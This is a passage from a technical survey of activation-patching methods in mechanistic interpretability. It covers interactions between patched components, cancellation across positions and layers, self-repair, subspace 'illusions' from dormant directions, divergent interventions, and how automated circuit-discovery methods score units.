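In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate GPT-2 XL's factual recall in its early-middle MLP blocks, restoring a window of neighbouring layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring such a window can have up to 1.75 times the summed effects of restoring its layers individually. When they patched one layer at a time, the peak effect was fairly weak.

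Part of this gap may come from measuring probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%, and three layers each add 1 to its logit. Each layer alone raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, a total of 5 points, but the three together raise it by 15.9 points. The joint patch looks about three times as strong as the sum of the single patches, even though the layers' contributions to the logit just add up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% whether they measured probability or the logit difference. They recommend patching single layers first and trying windows only if the single effects are small.

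A window also contains only neighbouring layers, and the layers that matter may not be neighbours. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need in order to answer prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Their method works as follows:

1. Find the earliest layer at which the model has finished with the name. To test a layer, copy its output at the name's position into all later layers and check that the answer is still "German".
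2. Starting from the name's embedding, feed the vector straight into a later layer. The layers in between get values from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", so they can't supply "German".
3. Keep the longest jump that leaves the answer intact, and repeat from there.

In the paper's illustration, the model has finished processing the name by layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump goes from there to layer 8. A window covering layers 4 to 8 would also restore the answer, but the effect would then be attributed partly to layers 5, 6 and 7, which weren't needed. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them.

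Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative set of layers for most facts, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. But the search gives layers inputs from several layers earlier, which never happens in an ordinary run, so a layer that the search can skip may still contribute when nobody intervenes.

If an early layer acts partly through a later one, the effects of single patches overlap. In the mediation circuit from earlier, patching A or B alone changes the output by 3, and so does patching both. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports what looks like a milder case. If all eight examples in a prompt have the label "cat", the language model Pythia-1B outputs "cat" even for a description of a dog. Liu copied in attention outputs from a run on the same description with correctly labelled examples, and measured how much of the lost probability of "dog" this restored.

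| Attention outputs restored in Pythia-1B | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 47.8% |
| Layer 11 | 42.4% |
| Layer 10 | 25.9% |
| All three, added up | 116.1% |
| All three, patched together | 98.4% |

However, the evidence for overlap is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the joint patch runs from 84% to 112%. When Liu tried all 560 sets of three layers, the same set recovered 113.5%, almost exactly the sum. The best set in that search, layers 7, 8 and 11, recovered 125.4%. Picking the three best single layers would have missed that set, because layer 8 recovered less than 11% alone.

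In the same model, patching several heads together recovered more than the sum of their individual effects. The best single head recovered 16.7%, so the effects of the top four, which Liu ranked by individual recovery, can add up to at most 66.8%. Patching them together recovered 87.6%. The difference was much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the best single layer recovered 6.7%. The effects of the top five layers can therefore add up to at most 33.5%, but patching them together recovered 89.2%. Some of this excess may again come from measuring probability. Still, a researcher who patched only single layers in Llama would probably have concluded that attention had little to do with the error.

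Liu describes the heads as sufficient but not necessary, because setting the heads with the largest direct contributions to zero did not weaken the wrong answer. However, restoring a head supplies information about the correct labels, whereas zeroing it only removes a push towards "cat", so the two experiments are not exact opposites.

### Queries, keys and values

Operations inside attention can interact so strongly that patching two of them together produces an answer that patching either one alone does not. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and recipient runs used different images and questions about different shapes.

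For example, suppose the recipient's image has a star, a heart, a moon and a square in panels 1 to 4, and the donor's has a moon, a square, a star and a heart. The recipient's question is about the star and the donor's is about the heart. In every case below, the model reads the letter from the recipient's image, so its answer identifies the panel it chose. The patches are at the word for the shape in the question. The percentages are the shares of test pairs in which the model gave the predicted answer.

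| Copied from the donor | What the heads match | Predicted panel | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Heart, in the recipient's layout | 2 | 81.0% |
| Keys | Star, in the donor's layout | 3 | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | Heart, in the donor's layout | 4 | 95.0% |
| Values | Star, in the recipient's layout | 1 (unchanged) | 95.4% |

Queries and keys each have a large and specific effect alone, but a researcher who measured only the logit difference between the letters in panels 4 and 1 might miss these effects, because each is on a different letter. Gandikota and colleagues chose prompts for which every combination predicts a different answer, so they could identify what each operation contributes and how the two combine.

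The null result for values calls for the same caution as the one for the name movers. Gandikota and colleagues explain that the values these heads read carry a panel's location, which is the same in both images. Swapping the values therefore changes nothing, even if the heads rely on them completely.

Patching the entire outputs of 16 heads, most of which are also among the query and key heads, moved the answer to panel 4 in 85.9% of pairs. This would be expected if a head's output depends on queries and keys together. The finer patch had a higher rate, 95.0%, but this doesn't imply that it is better, because the sets of heads are not identical.

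In some networks, a single operation accounts for the whole effect. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string. The network had to infer the rule from labelled examples in the prompt. They changed those labels in the recipient prompts to fit the other rule, then restored the queries, keys or values of the second attention layer, or the input to the MLP block after it, one at a time.

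Some networks saw both tasks, copying the first token and copying the last, equally often throughout training. In the 22 of 100 that learned to generalise, restoring the keys alone recovered both tasks completely, while restoring the MLP block's input recovered neither. Other networks trained mostly on last-token copying at first. In these, the keys were the main route for copying the first token and the MLP block was the main route for copying the last, though each also played a smaller part in the other task. Both groups had the same architecture and tasks, so how an effect divides among operations can depend on the order of training.

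The networks that started with last-token copying also show why recovery should not be read as a share of responsibility. Restoring the keys partly recovered last-token copying, but replacing the whole second attention layer's output with its average left accuracy on that task at 99.1%. The layer was therefore partly sufficient for the task but not necessary.

### Cancellation across positions and layers

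Automated searches for important edges usually give each edge one score for the whole prompt. If an edge has a score of +5 at one token position and −4 at another, the total is 1, so the search may discard the edge.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much cancellation between positions changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They ranked the edges once by the sum of their absolute scores at all positions, and once after letting positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. For comparison, rankings by a single method on different subsets of the data differed on 3.9%.

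Adding up scores across positions can also overstate an edge's importance, because small effects at many positions may outweigh a large effect at one. When Haklay and colleagues compared each edge's total with its largest score at any single position, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed, versus 3.6% for the control.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports milder cancellation. In five models, between 7% and 13% of the total absolute score cancelled across positions, and 64% to 74% of that total was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Having most of the score at one position limits how much can cancel, but even modest cancellation can reorder edges with similar totals, so the two findings are compatible. Both studies used gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, so summing their scores leaves out any interaction between positions.

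Such interactions can be large. In the shape task, Gandikota and colleagues found 16 heads that carry the chosen panel's location from the question to the position just before the answer. Replacing the values that these heads read from all earlier tokens changed the answer as predicted in 87.5% of pairs. Replacing only the values read from the word for the shape did so in 47.3%, from the question mark in 9.9%, and from any other token in at most 0.2%. Part of the gap arises because the measure counts only changed answers, and two replacements that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together.

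Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that consecutive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors have the same length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

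This makes the effects of single-layer patches hard to add up. Suppose the donor's layer 5 writes 10 in some direction, its layer 6 subtracts 2, and the recipient's layers write nothing in that direction.

- Patching layer 5 alone adds 8, because layer 6 recomputes and makes its usual correction.
- Patching layer 6 alone adds −2, because it copies a correction with nothing to correct. Layer 6 then looks as if it works against the behaviour.
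- Patching both adds 8, not the 6 that the single patches add up to.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence on patching comes from GPT-2, so effects that add up across its layers may not do so in Llama or Gemma. However, the finding is about the residual stream, and part of what a layer removes may not affect the answer.

### Compensation by later components

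A patch can also understate a component's contribution because later components respond to the patch. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt everything downstream.

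When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more to the answer. Some later MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. The researchers could not tell whether the later attention layer replaced only the ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer or also the information that other layers would have used. They suggest ablating several layers at once to find out.

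Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't appear in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

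Surprisingly, some of the compensation needs no response from any later head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. A head that supports the right answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and lowers the scale to $S'$. Dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

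$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The logit difference is less sensitive to rescaling, which raises the scores of both names. If the difference is 3.5, the same rescaling adds only 0.07.

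The type of ablation affects how often the normalisation scale falls. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Averaged across many layers and models, the change in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda consider this only a rough indication. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, to freeze the scale, or to patch paths instead of whole components.

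They trace another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This counts as self-repair under the definition, although nothing has replaced the head's function. The same arithmetic applies to any component whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. The term therefore covers both real backups, such as the heads that take over from the name movers, and ordinary cancellation.

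If the normalisation scale is constant, $S/S'$ is always 1 and the first term in the formula disappears. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The models predicted text almost as well as before, although they became overconfident.

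A common way of estimating a head's direct effect treats the normalisation scale as fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect, while in the model without normalisation it was zero. Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate when Baroni and colleagues used it on the residual stream in the indirect-object task. They conclude that its errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. Without normalisation, the heads' direct effects on the logits add up, but components still interact inside the attention and MLP blocks.

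### Causes that single patches miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that redundancy is a general problem for counterfactual tests, which check whether the effect would still have occurred without the cause. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and the rocks hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

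In preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Backup heads are like Billy's rock. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the causes already found and see whether new ones appear. In overdetermination, no single ablation has an effect, so the researcher has no known cause to start from. Mueller thinks some search over sets of components may be necessary.

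Mueller also recommends activating components in runs where they are normally inactive. This works when either of two redundant components is enough for the behaviour, since restoring one brings it back. But it fails if the behaviour needs any two of three heads. Restoring one head in a run that lacks all three has no effect, and neither does removing one from a run that has all three, because two are left. Each head scores zero in both directions, and the full effect appears only when at least two are patched together.

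It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller also acknowledged that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so each component is detectable. The alternative layers that Hochman and colleagues found in 2026 look more like preemption, because the researchers searched beyond the layers that the model normally relies on.

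Patching can also miss a component whose own effects cancel. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, patching a head that both disturbs the answer and triggers a correction may leave the output unchanged, even though the head has a large effect on the next component. Mueller therefore recommends keeping at least some components that affect other parts of a mechanism but not the output.

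### Measuring the interaction

Interaction and cancellation together could make a patch work at an intermediate granularity but fail at finer and coarser ones. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports such a case, but the report is too inconsistent to serve as evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct outputs that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 in some prompt formats but not others. According to Sandoval, copying layer 10's attention output from a correct run always fixes the error, while copying a whole layer or a single head never does.

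The paper contradicts itself on several points. It says that the fix needs all 32 heads, but also that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. One table reports a 0% success rate for single heads, while a figure reports 100% for each even-numbered head. The main text says the question-and-answer format always fails, but the appendix gives a prompt in that format as the example that always works.

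The prompts also differ in length. Sandoval matched positions by index and patched only those that both prompts have, so a vector for one word may have overwritten the vector for a different word. The whole-layer patches produced gibberish, which fits this explanation. Qasim and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream at every position gives exactly the donor's next token, so a correctly aligned patch should have produced a sensible first word.

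To settle whether an effect divides between two operations, a researcher needs four runs with the same prompts, with neither operation patched, each one patched alone, and both patched together. If $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ are the changes from the unpatched run, the interaction is

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

Testing every combination of queries, keys and values takes eight runs. Testing every combination of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer takes 4,096, which is feasible for a few prompts. Patching only single heads and pairs takes 78 runs, but this can miss interactions among three or more heads.

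Researchers can also look for where the interaction arises. An attention weight and a value interact inside the head, so their interaction is visible in the head's output. Heads in the same layer add their outputs, so any interaction between them must come from later components, the final normalisation step or the metric. A researcher can separate these sources by measuring the effect twice, once with everything downstream free to recompute and once with later components and normalisation scales frozen. The frozen measurement is better for describing the heads themselves, and the unfrozen one for predicting what the model will do.

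If the interaction is small compared with the joint effect, the researcher can credit each operation with its own share. If it is large, the report should attribute the effect to the combination. For the head at the start of this section, the report should state that the weight alone adds 1.6, the value alone adds 0.8 and the two together add 8.8, along with the losses of 8.0 and 7.2 in the other direction. When the joint effect is near zero, the researcher also needs the single patches, because two heads that contribute +3 and −3 have no interaction and no joint effect, just like two heads that contribute nothing.

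## Whether a narrow patch can create an effect the model does not use

When patching part of a layer changes the answer but patching the whole layer does not, the effects of the layer's parts may normally cancel out. The narrow patch may instead have created the effect by putting the layer into a state it never reaches on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer the second explanation for a case in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in an MLP block removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name in the indirect-object task, while patching the whole block slightly strengthened that preference.

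### Patching along a direction

Let $v$ be a vector of length one. The coordinate of an activation vector $h$ along $v$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$. To patch along $v$, the researcher gives the recipient's vector $h_r$ the coordinate of the donor's vector $h_d$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$h' = h_r + (v \cdot h_d - v \cdot h_r)\,v.$$

Suppose the activation has two coordinates, and the rest of the network uses only the second to compute the output. The recipient's activation is (1, 0) and the donor's is (−1, 0). The first coordinate tracks the difference between the prompts, while the second is 0 in both runs.

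For $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the recipient's coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the donor's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, -1)$. The result is (0, −1).

| Patch | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

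Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first coordinate causally disconnected, because its value never affects the output. They call the second dormant, because it hardly varies in normal use but would change the output if set to an unusual value. A patch along the diagonal picks up the difference between the runs from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the effect is proportional to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

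The last two rows also fit the first explanation. The two diagonals have opposite effects, which cancel when the researcher patches the whole vector. The arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between the explanations. The patch is also not fat-handed as a test of the diagonal, since it sets only the coordinate along that diagonal.

### A direction in layer 8

In the indirect-object task, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal using pairs of prompts that repeat John but introduce the two names in opposite orders, so the right answer to both is "Mary". If a patch transfers only the order signal, the model should wrongly avoid "Mary" and answer "John".

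They used distributed alignment search to train one direction for this purpose in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP block, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data.

The block's hidden vector has 3,072 numbers, but its output matrix reduces them to 768. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues split the trained direction into a part inside the null space and a part outside it. The parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split expected from the arithmetic. Every part of the residual stream is relevant to some later component, so for the residual stream they separated the part that the name movers' queries read from the part they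 don't.

| Patched site | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
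| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A reduction of 100% would leave the two names level on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, although that part can't affect anything by itself. The block's output depends only weakly on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but strongly after the patch. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without the part that the name movers ignore.

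Makelov and colleagues got an even stronger effect from an MLP block with random weights. They trained a direction in the random block's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that block's output to the real block's output. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so this is the best evidence that the direction depends on where the block is, not on what it has learned.

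Using more directions didn't remove the problem. A patch on 100 trained directions in the MLP block reduced the logit difference by 62%. Patching the two parts of each direction separately, which made the site 200 dimensions wide, lowered the reduction to 17%. In the residual stream, the same widening changed the reduction only from 190% to 200%.

They expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a block receives any signal passing along the stream, so some direction in its activations will track that signal. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some other direction in its activations could produce the signal, and a trained patch only has to combine the two.

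Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could instead contain two real signals that cancel. They consider this less likely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because it would be surprising if every block between two communicating components took part in the task. They also concede that their conclusion depends on treating the MLP block as a unit. If its activations could be freely mixed with those of attention heads, a rotation could make the suspect direction look like the proper one. They defend this choice by arguing that heads and MLP blocks seem to do different kinds of work.

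Makelov and colleagues suggest checking for such an effect by removing the null-space part, patching the whole component, and looking at which components write to the direction in ordinary runs. For the residual-stream direction, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update at a position goes through it, so no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch.

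### Edits that work where nothing was stored

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts and GPT-2 XL. For each pair, they trained a direction along which patching would make the model replace one fact with the other. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This often worked, but not when they removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole MLP activation.

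Every such patch has an equivalent change to the model's weights. Let $W$ be the block's output matrix. The patch changes the block's output by

$$a = \big(v \cdot (h_d - h_r)\big)\,Wv.$$

For any vector $b$ with $b \cdot h_r = 1$, replacing $W$ with $W + ab^\top$ changes the output for the recipient's activation to $Wh_r + a$, which is exactly the patched output. The added matrix has rank one, like the edits made by ROME, a method for editing single facts. The edit applies to every token and the patch to only one, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the answers.

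Conversely, they also approximated ROME's edits with interventions on one direction. The edits and interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. Without the null-space part, the interventions raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that the site was necessary or the best one to edit.

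*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with an edit meant to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. Wang and Veitch followed an earlier study that trained a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. The edit adds to each of these heads a vector that points from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. Wang and Veitch compared editing these heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads, and scored the model's answers for being both truthful and informative. Editing the chosen heads gave much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked like strong evidence that those heads were special.

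They then replaced this simple edit with an optimised one, training a small change to the attention output matrices, only at the heads being tested, to favour true answers over false ones. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as the same training applied to all heads, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing any one of five worked as well as training all heads, and none of the five had been good at separating true from false answers.

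Unlike patches, these edits are trained, and training can put information about the task into the edit, whereas copying a head's whole output can bring in only what the donor run computed. The result is therefore most relevant to methods that optimise a direction, such as distributed alignment search. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection to what the model treats as true. Still, Wang and Veitch make a good case that success at one site is little evidence of localisation unless the same optimisation fails at random sites.

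### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about distributed representations, and a good method should be able to find such facts.

Their main argument is about the null-space test. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a sound direction. But it also has a part in the null space:

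$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 5. Using only the second vector changes it from 1 to 1.8, 20% of that effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction sound, yet it fails their test.

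That figure depends on leaving the second vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the original code does, makes the output 5, so the sound direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling but incorrectly say that it makes the loss even larger. The suspect direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't separate the two. This happens because the output reads only one direction, and the relevant part of every other direction points along it. The MLP block's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

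The general point holds without this example. Activations from real inputs will usually vary partly inside the null space, because nothing prevents it. A faithful representation can therefore have a large null-space component, so the presence of one isn't enough to dismiss a direction.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments:

- The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right. They call this a failure to find anything, and say that their own studies routinely reach much higher rates.
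- The logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour. For example, this happens if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest.
- In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need only produce the donor's answer, so its success says little about how the model recalls facts.

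The third criticism seems right. In the conference version of their paper, which adds Geiger as an author and keeps the word "illusion", Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, because it uses new names and a new template. It also matters less for the link to fact editing, because an edit has to change only the fact in question.

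The first criticism is weaker. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the order signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. They trained directions in single heads of layer 8 and changed no answers, even in the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to carry the signal. Intervening on those two heads together changed fewer than 20% of answers. By the standard Wu and colleagues apply to the MLP block, these heads would not matter either.

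Both sides agree that patches like the one in layer 8 will be common, but they disagree about what to call them. The right name depends on what the patch is meant to show. The MLP direction can change the answer, but the model probably doesn't use it to carry the order of the names, because the block's output barely depends on that order in ordinary runs and a random block works at least as well.

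### States the model never reaches

Grant and colleagues treat the dormant direction as one case of a wider problem they call divergence. An intervention is divergent if it produces activations outside the range found on real inputs. Activations along a dormant direction by definition hardly vary across inputs, so any patch that changes them a lot is divergent.

Copying ordinary coordinates can have the same result. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. The donor's activation is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 1). Copying the donor's first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes, some pair of natural activations will produce a divergent one. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where combining coordinates from any two points gives another point in the box.

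They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. In all three cases, altered activations were farther from natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

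For many claims, divergence is harmless if it does not affect the later computation that the claim is about. For instance, if only the sign of a coordinate affects the answer, an unusually large value with the right sign does not undermine a claim about the answer. It might still mislead a researcher studying the next layer, where the size could matter. Wu and colleagues' point about null spaces applies here, since a null-space change at the site is harmless by itself.

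Harmful divergence can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a layer with four inputs feeds three units, and the network answers "A" if the units' total is positive. One of the units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit is 0 for all four, while the other two units recognise class A. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first example of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because the unit that no real example activates is at 0.5, while the other two are at 0.

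The damage may also appear only in another context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, which depends partly on a context signal. After the same intervention, the network outputs "A" when the signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the intervention, the signal must exceed 1.25 before any example in either class produces "C". A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

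To reduce divergence, they add a penalty when training the directions. When a patch should produce an activation that represents a particular value of each variable, they average natural activations that have both values, and the penalty grows with the patched activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a modified penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases.

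Lower divergence also correlated with better transfer. Grant and colleagues trained directions on one group of classes in the synthetic task and tested them on another. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. This is encouraging, but the test used only small networks and artificial data. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and an activation close to the natural ones can still trigger a hidden pathway.

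A whole-vector patch writes a vector that the model produced at that site in the donor run, although that vector may never occur alongside the recipient's other activations. A patch along a direction changes something more specific, but it combines parts of the donor and recipient vectors into one that the model may never produce. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted alignment maps are an extreme case, since their proof assigns patched codes to hidden states that no real input reaches.

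If patching a trained direction has an effect but patching the whole vector doesn't, a search through ordinary text can help to decide whether the narrow patch created the effect or cancellation hid it in the whole-vector patch. The researcher can look for prompts on which the seemingly dormant part varies without any intervention. If such prompts exist and the part affects the model's answers to them, the model does use the direction, and cancellation becomes a more plausible explanation for the null result on the original task. If a wide search finds none, the patch probably created the effect.

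## Whether different grains find different circuits

Finding a whole circuit requires deciding which of thousands of sites belong to it, so researchers usually leave the search to an algorithm. They choose the units, which may be components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the edges between them, or single neurons. The algorithm then scores each unit and discards those that seem unimportant. If the choice of units made no difference, a search over neurons would find the same circuit as a search over components, only in more detail.

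### How automated discovery chooses units

One approach is to patch each unit directly. ACDC, a widely used method from 2023, starts with every edge in the graph. It patches one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. It then tests the next edge with all earlier removals still in place.

The cheaper approach is edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients. If a unit's value is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, and $L$ measures the model's performance, the unit's score is

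$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings. The researcher then keeps the units with the largest scores, such as the top 10%.

These methods can disagree even when they use the same units. Suppose edges A and B both carry 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is A + B, capped at 1.

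- ACDC tests A first. B alone keeps the output at 1, so ACDC removes A. Removing B as well would lower the output to 0, so B stays.
- EAP gives both edges a score of 0, because a small decrease in either one leaves the output at 1 if B or A makes up for it, and the gradient at a ceiling is flat.
- EAP-IG gives both edges a score of the same size. The output depends on them over the first half of the line between the prompts and is flat over the second half.

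ACDC therefore returns B, EAP returns neither edge, and EAP-IG returns both. Any comparison between grains has to allow for disagreements of this kind.

### An edge circuit scored by its nodes

Miller and colleagues gave the first systematic warning about scoring in 2024. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

Miller and colleagues' main example was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had defined this circuit by its edges, but they tested it by mean-ablating whole nodes, the heads outside the circuit. The remaining heads produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test leaves the connections between the remaining heads in place, including those that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median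 score was well over 100%.

A score above 100% means that, on balance, the ablated edges normally lower the logit difference. The circuit therefore exaggerates the behaviour it should reproduce, and it does so on the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

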